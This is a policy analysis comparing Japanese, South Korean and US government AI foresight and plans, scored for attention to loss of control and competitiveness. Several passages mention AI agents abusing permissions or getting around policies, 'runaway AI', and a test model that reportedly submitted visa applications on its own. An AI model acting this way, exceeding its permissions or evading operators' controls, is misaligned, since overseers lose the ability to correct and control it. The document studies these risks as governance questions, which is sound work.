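A topic is a short description of something that people might achieve in the next 30 years. One example from the latest survey is the wide use of AI and robots to create new jobs, make working patterns more varied and halve average working hours. Eight committees, each with about 12 experts, wrote the 836 topics of the twelfth survey. Seven covered fields of science and technology, including one for AI and digital services. The eighth covered social problems and could ask the other committees to consider particular points of view. Yumiko Kajiwara, who chaired the steering committee above them, also sat on the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Cabinet Office body that directs national science policy.

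More than 4,700 experts took part in the survey, according to Kyakkan Nihon's *Coexistence through Merged and Crossed Boundaries*. They chose which topics to rate and answered online in two rounds in the summer of 2024.

| What experts rate | What NISTEP means by it | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Present importance for Japan, for example through people's happiness, solutions to global problems or new knowledge | Five grades, from very high to very low |
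| International standing | Japan's present position against other advanced countries in research or business or, for some topics, in laws and systems | The same five grades |
| Technical date | When the topic becomes feasible somewhere in the world | Five-year periods to 2055, later, or never |
| Social date | When it comes into general use in Japan | The same periods |
| Priority actions | What Japan should do first to reach each of the two dates | Up to three from a list that includes funding, training, ethics and regulation |

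Experts can also answer "don't know" to the first four, and add a short comment.

### 122 topics about AI

In their November 2025 analysis, Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched the roughly 10,000 topics in the whole series for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent and found 122. The number per survey was 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, fell to none in 2010, and rose to 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth survey. It follows the rise and fall of enthusiasm for AI with a delay, since the committees write topics several years before the results come out. A keyword search would miss a topic about machine learning or robots that didn't use either term.

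The subjects changed too. In the 1980s and 1990s the committees imagined computer chips joined to living cells and workstations that would replace a secretary. The recent topics are more practical, such as tools for diagnosis, farming and public services. These are some of the importance scores from the twelfth survey:

| Topic | Importance |
|---|---|
| AI that creates jobs and halves working hours | 86 |
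| AI that drafts and compares designs for infrastructure | 86 |
| Preventing the spread of disinformation | 85 |
| General-purpose AI that outperforms experts | 79 |
| Response measures to the singularity, when AI surpasses humans | 78 |
| A database that quantifies how good food tastes | 78 |
| AI that can explain its judgements | 76 |
| A personal AI dedicated to one individual | 63 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa don't give the formula. The usual method is to give each answer a number and take the average. For example, "very high" might count as 100, "high" as 75, "neither" as 50, "low" as 25 and "very low" as 0. If 40 of 100 experts then answer "very high", 40 "high" and 20 "neither", the score is 80. It is also 80 if 60 answer "very high" and 40 "neither", so the score doesn't show how far the experts agreed. The survey's main results use a different index, from 0 to 2, on which the top topic,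 better reuse of materials in battery production, scored 1.95. The two sets of numbers can't be compared directly without the formula.

Neither scale measures risk, because NISTEP does not ask how likely an event is or how much harm it would do. Experts may give a topic a high score because they want it, as with shorter working hours, or because it would prevent something they fear, such as disinformation. They also rate its current importance, so someone who expects AI to surpass humans in 2045 could reasonably give preparations for it a low score.

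Different people rated different topics, so small gaps between scores mean little. A one-point difference on this scale can't show that Japanese experts care slightly more about building superhuman AI than about preparing for it, and the tie with the database of tastes doesn't show that they consider the singularity trivial.

### How a questionnaire shapes a frame

NISTEP says the survey covers science and technology that is important to Japan and that the country should start promoting now, together with the social systems it will need. A committee that follows this description will write about things to achieve, so it can include a danger only by listing a countermeasure, such as the measures against disinformation.

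For the singularity topic, "achieved" most naturally means that the response measures exist. The experts therefore forecast when Japan will have its measures, but not when AI will surpass people or what would happen if the measures came too late. A planner could compare this date with the one for AI that outperforms experts, but the respondents rated each topic separately.

Experts must answer the question on international standing for every topic. For the singularity, they have to compare Japan's measures with those of other advanced countries. Japan could lead the world in such measures even if no country's measures worked. The question makes sense for batteries, where being behind means losing sales, but a country's standing is little evidence of whether people could correct a dangerous system.

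Two survey topics allow a rough comparison of how wording affects scores. A 2019 topic described a society in which AI is widespread and 30 per cent of working-age people do not work. It scored 62. The twelfth survey's topic on new jobs and halved working hours also describes AI doing much of today's work, but it scored 86. Different experts answered the two surveys, five years apart and on either side of ChatGPT's release, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to wording. It is, however, consistent with experts reading "important" as "worth promoting".

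Repeating the questions may also hide unusual worries. NISTEP warns in its guide to the survey that the method tends to obscure minority opinions. If only a few respondents feared losing control of AI, their view would be hard to see in the averages.

The questionnaire discourages attention to danger but does not prevent it. An expert can answer that a topic will never be achieved, choose ethics or stricter regulation as a priority, or propose another topic in the comments. A committee could also have written a topic about shutting down AI systems that resist.

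The survey is also not the only source of the competitiveness frame. For *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research 2025* (2025), the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a state research funder, used expert analysis and workshops instead of a mass questionnaire. Its staff identified "responding to AI risks" as one of three main currents in AI research, and wrote that concern had shifted from ethical principles towards risks and threats. But they also argued that AI determines a country's industrial and scientific competitiveness, and presented trustworthy AI as a field in which Japan could build a strength. The method seems to have allowed more discussion of risk, but the national purpose was the same.

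### The parts of the survey that ask wider questions

The expert questionnaire is only one of the four parts of NISTEP's survey. In the visioning part, the institute asked members of the public, especially young people, what future they wanted. Their answers led to six visions, including a society without anxiety about survival, in which technology gives people more room in their lives.

The scenario part started from those visions. According to NISTEP, 46 experts and practitioners met in 14 workshops, and 40 members of the public commented on the drafts. For each of four themes, the experts and practitioners wrote scenarios of growth, collapse and transformation, and looked for the turning points between the scenarios. Two questions came up across the themes: whether a divided society could hold together, and whether people could live with AI and robots without losing their creativity and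 autonomy. In one path to collapse, people depend on AI so much that their creativity disappears.

In the transformation scenarios, robots do 70 per cent of the work and people do the other 30 per cent, a split chosen to leave room for original ideas. Caring for others becomes the main kind of job, and countries are not racing each other. The paper recommends moving away from policy that stresses only competition and efficiency, and doing stronger work on the ethical and social effects of AI.

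This is good evidence that NISTEP cares about more than national standing, but weaker evidence that it is concerned about loss of control. The scenarios are mainly about coexistence, and they describe AI systems as partners whose well-being people might one day try to measure. They cover the possibility that AI will make people dependent or passive, but NISTEP's summary of them doesn't include a system that works against its users.

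### From the survey to the science plan

The survey was meant to inform the seventh five-year science and innovation plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026. NISTEP published the expert ratings in May 2025, early enough for the drafters to use them. Its comprehensive report, with the combined results, came out three weeks before the Cabinet's decision, so it could have affected the plan only if the drafters saw it before publication.

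The best evidence that the survey reached the planners is in the plan's background papers. The Cabinet Office's *Visions of the Nation and Society for Science, Technology and Innovation* lists NISTEP's six public visions beside those of the Science Council of Japan, JST, the business federation Keidanren and other bodies. It leaves out the expert ratings, but it was a list of visions for society, so officials may have used the ratings elsewhere. The public visions, which demonstrably reached officials, were the part of the survey that experts had least to do with.

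The Cabinet Office's *Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan* (2026) doesn't name the survey in its first chapter, where the drafters explain their reasoning. Its framing is also far from NISTEP's scenarios. The plan describes advanced technology as the front line of fierce competition between states and promises closer links between science and national security. Japan has fallen from fourth to 13th place in highly cited research papers, and the government wants it to be third within ten years. The Nation (2026) reported that this was the first such plan to promote research with both military and civilian uses, and that the target for public and private investment rose from 120 to 180 trillion yen.

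The drafters write about the "light and shadow" of technology. The shadows they list include changes to employment, leaks of personal data and growing inequality, and they want the public to help decide how society uses new technology. These concerns are close to those in the scenarios, but they are too common to trace to NISTEP. Kajiwara's two roles are also inconclusive, because she could have carried the survey's ideas into the council or the council's priorities into the survey.

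*Outlook for Technological Progress*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reproduces slides from NISTEP's comprehensive report. Officials outside NISTEP have therefore read the results, but a citation alone does not show that the results influenced policy.

### The AI law and the plans under it

Japan's first law on AI came fully into force on 1 September 2025. According to *Trends and Essential Issues in Japan's Science and Technology Law and Policy on AI* (Nakayama, 2025), the law aims to improve people's lives and develop the economy. Its first principle is to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and raise the industry's international competitiveness. The others are coordinated work from basic research to everyday use, transparency to keep development and use appropriate, and a leading role in international cooperation.

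Under Article 7, businesses should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries. They must also cooperate with government measures, but the law contains no penalties. Article 16 allows the state to investigate problems and give guidance. Nakayama accepts that this light regulation protects competitiveness but argues that it could also hold companies back, because they can't tell what is legal or who is responsible when AI injures someone. When an upper house committee approved the bill, it asked the government, in an attached resolution, to consider binding rules, scaled to the risk, if new dangers appeared that existing law couldn't handle.

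The law requires a basic plan for AI, and the Cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. In it, the Cabinet warned that Japan had fallen behind even countries with smaller economies and that the gap was growing every year, and proposed "trustworthy AI" as the remedy, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). At the meeting that approved the draft, the internal affairs minister warned against relying too much on foreign generative AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters (Third Meeting): Summary of Proceedings* (2025). The Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for a fuller version with investment targets by the summer.

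MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported that the Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026. The plan's drafters thought that the spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves, had changed the situation within six months. A survey held every five years can fall behind changes this fast, and NISTEP's experts had given their ratings in 2024.

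Japan's Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026), the version that went to the headquarters, is mainly a plan for putting AI to work. The drafters want Japan to specialise in AI for particular industries and for robots, and to reduce its dependence on any one country or company, which they call "AI sovereignty". They also devote more attention to danger than the law does:

- technical risks, such as a chain of malfunctions that causes a large outage
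- social risks, such as unclear responsibility and lost jobs
- security risks, such as cyberattacks in which AI agents find a weakness, plan the attack and carry it out on their own

In response, they want developers to build control functions into their models. They also propose a much larger AI safety institute, with more technical staff and the means to evaluate whether powerful models threaten the nation's safety.

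### Where the documents score

Only one of the survey's 836 topics, on the singularity, clearly comes near loss of control. A strict reader would score it 0, because AI could surpass people and still obey them. A generous reader would score it 1, because the response measures it mentions would be needed only if something could go wrong. The Japanese term for these measures, *taiō sochi*, fits both readings, since it can mean countermeasures to a threat or simply arrangements for a new situation. The scenarios, as NISTEP summarises them, score 0 because they include a general warning about dependence but not the possibility that people could no longer take decisions back.

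The draft of the second AI plan is about 20 pages long, and its passages on risk also score 0. The cyberattacks it describes appear to be the work of hostile users, and the outages appear to be ordinary faults. Control functions and a stronger institute would both help against a system that evaded its operators, but the draft doesn't connect them with that danger.

The cost test can't be applied to the survey ratings, because the experts score topics without giving reasons. The AI law clearly favours competitiveness, both in its first principle and in its lack of penalties. The result for the second plan is mixed. Its drafters would probably keep the tests for threats to national safety even if these cost Japanese companies some sales, but that concern is about security. Otherwise, they promise to combine innovation with responses to risk and don't say which would take priority if the two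 conflicted. They hope to make trustworthiness a Japanese speciality that other countries will want, which would be a much weaker reason to pursue it if trustworthy AI sold badly.

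## South Korea: future planning for a top-three AI power

Japan puts most of its technology foresight into one large survey, but in South Korea several institutes publish forecasts, including the government's AI safety institute. The overriding goal of the government's AI plan is to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

### Three research bodies and a parliamentary institute

The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) looks furthest ahead. It scheduled a May 2026 forum on the year 2050 to present the first results of the country's seventh Science and Technology Foresight Survey, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI, Climate, and Demographic Cliff' Approaching Simultaneously*. Its staff had identified five long-term trends: changing social values, AI and digital technology, a shrinking population, the climate crisis and an uncertain world order.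 Treating AI as one of five pressures helps officials see connections, such as the one between automation and a shrinking workforce, but it leaves less room to consider the dangers of particular AI systems.

The National Assembly Futures Institute works for legislators rather than ministers, so it is independent but has weak influence, much like Estonia's parliamentary think tank.

The Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi) tries to identify digital technologies that will become important. For its 2026 outlook, SPRi (2025) took 100 candidates from reports by the EU, the World Economic Forum, the UN Development Programme and the consultancy Gartner. It then ran a Delphi survey, first with futures researchers and then with specialists in the technologies, who judged each candidate's novelty, impact and feasibility. They kept 30 "signals", 16 of them new since the previous year. SPRi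 sorts these into weak signals, emerging signals and established trends. The new trends include AI agents and AI chips, and the new weak signals include "decentralized AI alignment" and quantum sensing.

SPRi also looked for signals in the titles of research papers from 2007 to 2025. Its staff used a language model to turn each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings had similar numbers. They sorted the titles into 100 clusters and compared the clusters from one year to the next, which showed topics appearing, merging and disappearing.

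Alignment research is meant to reduce a danger, so its presence on the list suggests that some of the experts had that danger in mind. But SPRi treats it as a promising technology, like quantum sensing. It wants the list to guide research spending and industrial strategy and to identify new technologies early, not to warn of harm. A funder who followed the list might pay for alignment research, which could help against loss of control, without learning why it is needed.

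The focus on competitiveness is clearest at the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public agency for digital policy. Of the agency's 12 trends for 2026, as listed by Digital Today, two are openly about rivalry. One is about competition over AI infrastructure and the other about "technological sovereignty" as the key to winning. The NIA also expects AI agents to transform work through collaboration and automation. The trend most directly about danger concerns AI-driven cyberattacks, and the agency's answer is smarter security technology.

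Like SPRi, the NIA started from other organisations' forecasts. This covers a wide field with little work, but if those organisations overlook a danger, the Korean lists will probably omit it too.

### How the safety institute turns news into scenarios

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened in November 2024, six months after Seoul hosted an international AI summit. It writes its own scenarios and has published a forecast every quarter since August 2025. In Britain, the equivalent institute helped the government's foresight office write its scenarios.

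Korea AISI's *AI Safety Forecasting Methodology* (2025) describes how to build a quarterly network of keywords from news stories. Each week, research firms and experts with doctorates choose eight to ten news items, spread as evenly as possible across policy, industry, technology and other subjects. The experts pick five keywords for each item and put them in a standard form, so that "evaluate" becomes "evaluation". A story about British tests of a language model might produce "UK", "AISI", "LLM", "test" and "risk". They then link every keyword in an item to the other four, which makes ten links, and join all the quarter's items into one network through the keywords they share.

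The researchers use three measures to find the most central words. Weighted degree adds up a word's links. Eigenvector centrality is higher for words linked to other well-connected words. Betweenness centrality is higher for words that bridge separate parts of the network. The institute uses a network because it expects the whole to change more slowly than its parts, so the words at its centre should stay influential for some time.

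For the first edition, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Forecast Report*, used 98 articles from May to July 2025, which gave them 249 keywords and 970 links. They sorted the most central words into three themes and built a scenario on each:

- Governments take the lead through laws, standards and compulsory tests, with the EU's AI Act as a model. Countries coordinate better, but too much regulation might slow innovation.
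- Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the lead, and their testing methods become the standard. They respond quickly to new risks, but public oversight may weaken.
- The United States and China each certify AI systems and refuse to recognise the other's certificates. Countries stop sharing information about risks and incidents.

GO-Science staff combined several uncertainties to make each scenario, whereas the Korean researchers imagined a single theme becoming dominant in each of theirs. All three Korean futures are about who makes the rules for AI, and none covers what an AI system might do if the rules failed. The method requires the experts to put forward the most likely scenario, but Jang and colleagues published three without ranking them.

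The second edition covered August to October 2025. Jang and colleagues used 125 articles and found 232 keywords and 849 links. They kept the same three themes but paid more attention to AI agents, and they expected the safety of autonomous systems to become a central challenge.

### Why a central word is not a serious danger

The network measures what the sampled articles discuss, which may have little to do with how dangerous anything is. An article that dismisses loss of control adds the same links as one that warns of it. A danger that no journalist has noticed adds none, although foresight staff most want to find dangers of that kind. The experts may also consider less central words they think are important, but those words come from the same articles.

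The rankings rest on small numbers of articles. A word gains four links for each article it appears in, so dividing its weighted degree by four gives the number of articles. In the first edition "risk" had a weighted degree of 68, which means it appeared in 17 of the 98 articles, as did "UK" and "AISI". In the second edition "framework" scored only 20, or five articles out of 125. It still came first for eigenvector centrality, and Jang and colleagues concluded that frameworks had become the organising principle of safety work. "Agent AI" also scored 20. Five articles are thin evidence for the researchers' claim that worry about agents was growing, though they may well be right.

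The totals don't quite fit the method either. At ten links per article, the first edition should have about 980 links, close to the 970 reported. The second should have 1,250, but only 849 were reported. The researchers may have merged repeated links or left out some articles, but they don't explain the difference, so comparisons between the two editions are uncertain.

| Edition | News covered | Leading word | Subjects of the three scenarios |
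|---|---|---|---|
| First | May to July 2025 | Risk | Legal norms; company-led testing; geopolitical rivalry |
| Second | August to October 2025 | United States | Regulation; company-led frameworks; geopolitical rivalry |
| Third | November 2025 to January 2026 | Regulation | The same three as in the second |
| Fourth | February to April 2026 | Governance | Evaluation; the behaviour of AI agents; shared responsibility |
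| Fifth | May to July 2026 | AISI | Cooperation between safety institutes; companies' race to secure AI agents; national security |

The leading word has changed every time, which fits poorly with the idea that central words keep their influence, although many of the same words stay near the top. The institute still treats each change as a turning point. Korea AISI's *Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) interpreted the rise of "regulation" as a sign that AI safety was becoming a matter of formal governance and public accountability. In May 2026 Korea AISI announced that "governance" was the first word to lead on all three measures. It had already reported in the first edition that "risk" led on all three, although "risk" had tied with two other words on one measure.

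The fifth edition shows how far the choice of articles can determine the result. Korea AISI covers only foreign news and gives priority to the work of AI safety institutes. In September 2026 it found that "AISI", the abbreviation for such institutes, was the most central word on all three measures. It read this as growing attention to the bodies that put safety policy into practice, but also warned that the rankings reflect its own monitoring priorities and do not represent all news about AI safety. The warning is fair and leaves little support for the claim that attention is growing.

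On the scale for loss of control, the first edition scores 1 over seven pages because it mentions the danger once, in a list of risks from language models. The second scores 0 over eight pages because its passages on agents don't mention that people might be unable to stop the agents. The fourth edition comes closer with a scenario about the long-term behaviour of autonomous systems, but the institute's summary describes this as a matter of managing operational risks.

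The researchers' recommendations go beyond competitiveness despite these low scores. They include shared definitions of risk, anonymous incident reports, cheap testing tools for small developers, and continued exchange of safety information between countries that distrust each other. But the researchers' method starts from the words used in news coverage, and most of the news they collect is about policy and companies. British officials began with questions about how AI systems might behave and wrote far more about loss of control.

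### The AI Action Plan

In February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT published the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. The committee had started work the previous September and held about 100 meetings in three months. The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, with responsible ministries and deadlines. About four-fifths of the deadlines are in 2026. The plan's targets are at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028, Korean models that reduce dependence on foreign ones, and first place by 2030 in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the world.

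Task 13 is a national superintelligence institute, which the science ministry should open by the end of 2026. The drafters describe a race towards AI with general human abilities, and want a state body to secure technologies that could overturn the balance of power in AI. The task covers the institute's researchers, funding, independence and legal basis, but does not include research on how people would keep a superintelligence under control. Officials at the Canadian workshop had considered superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction, but the drafters of task 13 present it as a technology Korea must not be late to build.

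The last of the 99 entries is devoted to safety. It calls public safety in the age of AI a top priority for the country's survival and prosperity. It also argues that winning the competition in safety technology means winning a global competition for trust, which will benefit Korean citizens and companies. Only the first reason would pass the cost test. The entry gives the safety institute substantive work, including joint research with its American, British and Japanese counterparts and a testing framework compatible with other countries' rules. It lists disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as dangers but not loss of control, so it scores 0 on that measure.

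A passage on cybersecurity is harder to score. The drafters warn that AI agents might malfunction, abuse their permissions or get around policies, and tell the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare countermeasures by the end of 2026. In a note, they suggest logging what agents do, blocking unauthorised actions and requiring approval for access. A strict reader would give the passage 0, the lowest score, because the operators can evidently still block the agent. A generous reader would give it 4, the highest, because an agent that evades its rules is a small case of loss of control and two bodies have a duty to act. The scale needs a better rule for partial loss of control.

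The drafters are franker about regulation than most governments. They write that they first considered delaying the AI Basic Act, Korea's main law on AI, which came into force in January 2026. They settled for amendments because a delay would have needed the National Assembly's agreement. They found some of the Act's rules unclear or impractical, and thought developers should have had more time to invest in trust and safety. They also fear that overlapping AI laws could seriously damage national competitiveness. One of their proposed changes would extend protection to everyone an AI system affects, not just its users. They also want to simplify paperwork and test a system in which AI businesses may do anything the law does not forbid. Overall, their proposals clearly favour competitiveness.

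The dates suggest that Korean foresight had little chance to shape the plan. The drafters finished a first version in November 2025, shortly before SPRi published its signals and about six months before KISTEP's forum. The safety institute's first forecast came out in time, and its call for compatible testing standards resembles part of task 99. But that idea was already common among safety institutes, and the ministry could have asked its own institute directly.

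### Preparing for human-level AI

On 27 August 2026 the science ministry held a meeting on "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Era". Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* describes three presentations. Kim Jae-cheol, of the university KAIST, said Korea could obtain top-tier models through more computing power, more data and wider government use of Korean models. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor, proposed settling in advance how workers, companies, data providers and the state would share the costs and benefits of AI. Lee Min-ho, from a medical school, discussed work, health care and education, and called for measures to protect young people's jobs.

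The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the AGI era "an inevitable future". Foresight staff would normally treat its arrival as uncertain and ask what to do if it came late, came suddenly or went wrong, but the ministry took one future as given and planned for it. The three presentations covered acquiring the technology, changing the economy and helping society adjust. None was about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves, although someone may have raised this in the discussion that followed. The social concerns were serious, but all were about the effects of technology that worked as intended.

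### The director's promise

Kim Myung-joo, the safety institute's first director, promised at its opening to assess the risks of AI and prevent or reduce them, and to support Korean companies in "minimizing risk factors that hinder their global competitiveness", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*.

The two promises often lead to the same work, since foreign customers avoid unreliable products. They can lead to different decisions when a danger does not hurt sales. Suppose a Korean model gives strangers good instructions for writing malware, its paying customers don't know or mind, and testing it would delay its release. The first promise would still give the institute a reason to test the model, but the second would not until a foreign buyer or regulator objected. Kim did not say which promise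 would take priority, so the result of the cost test is "unclear".

The director may have chosen his words to suit his audience. The guests included the chief technology officer of KT, a large telecoms company, and that day 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a cooperation agreement. The institute needs companies' expertise and probably access to their models, so he had good reason to present it as useful to business. He may not have meant that sales came first, but companies that joined on those terms could reasonably complain if they later lost a contract because of the institute's tests.

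The scale gives a very different result. The newspaper describes the institute's purpose as responding to risks from AI's technical limits, misuse and loss of control. That description scores 4, though it is a single sentence by a journalist. The director's own two promises score 0. The institute is hard to classify because it has a duty to deal with loss of control but has not said it would accept costs to do so. The Basic Act is firmer evidence. Its article on the institute, as presented in slides by Korea AISI (2025), opens with protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. That purpose would still apply if protection cost companies money, but the opening does not mention loss of control.

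It is unclear from the institute's later work how much attention it will give to loss of control. MLex reported Kim as saying that leading safety institutes are turning from hypothetical threats posed by the models themselves to malicious use, and that his own would spend part of a much larger 2026 budget on testing. If it follows the others, loss of control may get little of that money. But the institute is also working on a map of AI risks with the Institute for Security and Technology, which cites growing concern about "diminishing human control of autonomous systems" as a reason for the project. The Korean side proposed studying those risks from a national security standpoint.

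## United States: an AI strategy after the end of long-range intelligence forecasts

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Four weeks later, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the country's best-known foresight office and withheld the forecast its staff had drafted.

The office was the Strategic Futures Group, part of the National Intelligence Council. The Council's officers, the government's most senior experts on particular regions and subjects, usually spend their time reconciling the views of the intelligence agencies. The group's main job was instead *Global Trends*, a public series the Council began in 1997. A new edition came out every four or five years and looked 15 to 20 years ahead, according to The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. The Council timed new editions for the start of a presidential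 term, when officials were writing a new security strategy.

By tradition, American intelligence analysts do not recommend policy. Sherman Kent, an early CIA analyst whose ideas shaped the profession, thought they should examine alternative courses "without indicating choice", according to Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*. The Council also printed a disclaimer, much like the British and Canadian ones, that its report gave the Council's own perspective, and not US policy or the agreed view of the intelligence agencies. Value Match's *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040*, a repost that wrongly credits the CIA, reproduces the disclaimer.

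The Global Trends series also illustrates the gap between warning and action. Earlier editions had described a possible pandemic, but after COVID-19 the National Intelligence Council admitted in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that it had "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive one could be.

### Two words on runaway AI

*Global Trends 2040*, the 2021 edition from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Council's parent body, contains five scenarios: Renaissance of Democracies, A World Adrift, Competitive Coexistence, Separate Silos, and Tragedy and Mobilization. They differ mainly in how states deal with one another, and none depends on how AI systems behave.

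ODNI discusses AI mostly in *Technology*, a 12-page chapter. Two of the chapter's four main findings are about rivalry, one on competition for "technology supremacy" and the other on the race for dominance between the United States and China. The staff expected that countries that could afford to adopt AI early would gain disproportionately, and that armies that used it would gain strong advantages.

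They also described race dynamics, writing that competitive pressure might force countries trying to catch up to choose technologies before anyone fully understood the implications. The risks they had in mind were wasted investment and "falling hopelessly behind", not the release of unsafe systems.

Several other passages touch on control. The staff wrote that wider use of AI in warfare raises the risk of "unintended engagement or escalation" and that opaque systems make "intentional misdirection" more likely. They did not say whether they meant people using AI to mislead others or the system itself misleading its users. A chart of AI's development to 2060 notes that the arrival and abilities of human-level AI are unclear.

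The chapter's last paragraph, on threats to life on a global scale, lists "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The staff did not explain how AI might run away, so the chapter scores 1 on the scale for loss of control.

The cost test is hard to apply here because the analysts may not recommend policy and so propose few measures. In the paragraph on existential threats, however, the staff favoured preparing early even though such events are "expensive to prepare for". Their reason was unrelated to American standing, so the paragraph fits the safety frame, although most of the chapter fits the competitiveness frame.

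### The closure and the missing edition

Gabbard announced the closure on 20 August 2025 as part of a plan to cut her office by more than 40 per cent (ODNI, 2025). In the accompanying fact sheet, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and said that members of a "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed the draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities".

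Poor analysis and conflict with the president's priorities are separate complaints. If the analysis was poor, Gabbard had good reason to send the draft back. But a conflict with the president's priorities is not evidence of poor analysis, since an honest account of the next 20 years may include things a president would rather not hear. The fact sheet gives no example of a broken standard, and Gabbard did not release the draft, so outsiders can't check the complaint about the analysis. It could still be true, because political views can unintentionally affect judgements about which trends deserve a chapter.

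The National Interest's critic called the accusations nonsensical to anyone who knew the series, and argued that few other intelligence products were so detached from current policy debates. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also denied that the reports had a political agenda. He is not neutral, because intelligence staff did much of the work on each edition under the outgoing administration. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials suspected that the real problem was climate change, which had become awkward for a government that favours fossil fuels.

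If they are right, the government lost its long-range analysis of AI because of a dispute about something else. The fact sheet does not mention AI as a subject of the draft.

Restarting the series would be slow, because staff have to begin work months before a new president takes office. If nobody restarts it before the next administration arrives in 2029, at least eight years will have passed without an edition. Gabbard also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts, so the closure was part of a wider shift towards short-term work.

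### Further departures in 2026

The Council survived, but Gabbard moved it to her headquarters. She resigned in May 2026, and Bill Pulte, the acting director, started with lay-offs at the National Counterterrorism Center. William Ruger, the deputy who oversaw the Council, left soon afterwards, reportedly with several of its senior staff. Just before handing over, Pulte announced another round of dismissals that would leave about 30 per cent fewer staff than a few weeks earlier, though Griffin notes that the New York Times doubted how many of these cuts had happened.

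The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in late July. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had avoided giving senators a direct answer about who won the 2020 election. Griffin argues that this would hardly encourage analysts who watched it to deliver unwelcome findings. That is a guess about morale, but a reasonable one. It matters for foresight because scenario writers who fear dismissal will probably leave out the futures that most need discussing.

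### Who looks ahead now

No single body has taken over the group's work on AI. Parts of it fall to the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department, Congress and a new White House task force, all of which address narrower questions or look less far ahead.

| Body or document | What it covers on AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends* (ended 2025) | AI as one of several forces shaping the world | 15 to 20 years ahead |
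| Annual Threat Assessment | Rivals' and criminals' use of AI, among many other threats | Mainly the coming year |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | Dangerous abilities of AI models, and how foreign models compare | The present |
| Government Accountability Office | Effects of AI, and how federal agencies manage it | Varies by study |
| Super Intelligence Force | Cyberattacks, biological risks, control of models | 120 days to finish its work |

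The Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence agencies' yearly public report to Congress, lists threats for officials to deal with rather than describing possible futures. In the March 2025 edition, the agencies wrote that China was trying to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The report is organised by adversary, so it has an obvious place for that finding but not for a danger from an American company's own system.

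In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus makes sense for testing but is bad for foresight, where the most useful subjects are often dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet.

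The centre's position has also become uncertain. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report to it informally. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some public work continues, with NIST taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. But reporting informally to the White House could make it harder for the centre to publish results the White House dislikes.

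The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch, is the closest thing the United States still has to a state foresight institution. It has had a Center for Strategic Foresight since 2018, and its staff write assessments of new technologies, including generative AI. Because it works for Congress, no intelligence director can close it, but its main work is checking how well agencies run their programmes.

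### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the task force on 4 October 2026 and put Clayton in charge. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), he said he wanted America to continue "to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and the group to protect Americans' interests. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

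The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day working period that should end in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first decision was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and essential services; biological dangers and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The advisers could look as far ahead as 2040 within the 120 days, but they would have less time than the Council's staff spent on an edition of *Global Trends*.

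The third subject, "model control", might bring loss of control into official work. If the term means keeping AI systems from acting against their operators, the commission scores 4 on the scale, because a named body has to study the danger and report. If it means controlling who has access to the models, the commission scores 0. The first reading fits the task force's early work better. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was a test model from Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force told companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Emil Michael, from the Pentagon, is building a system for reporting them.

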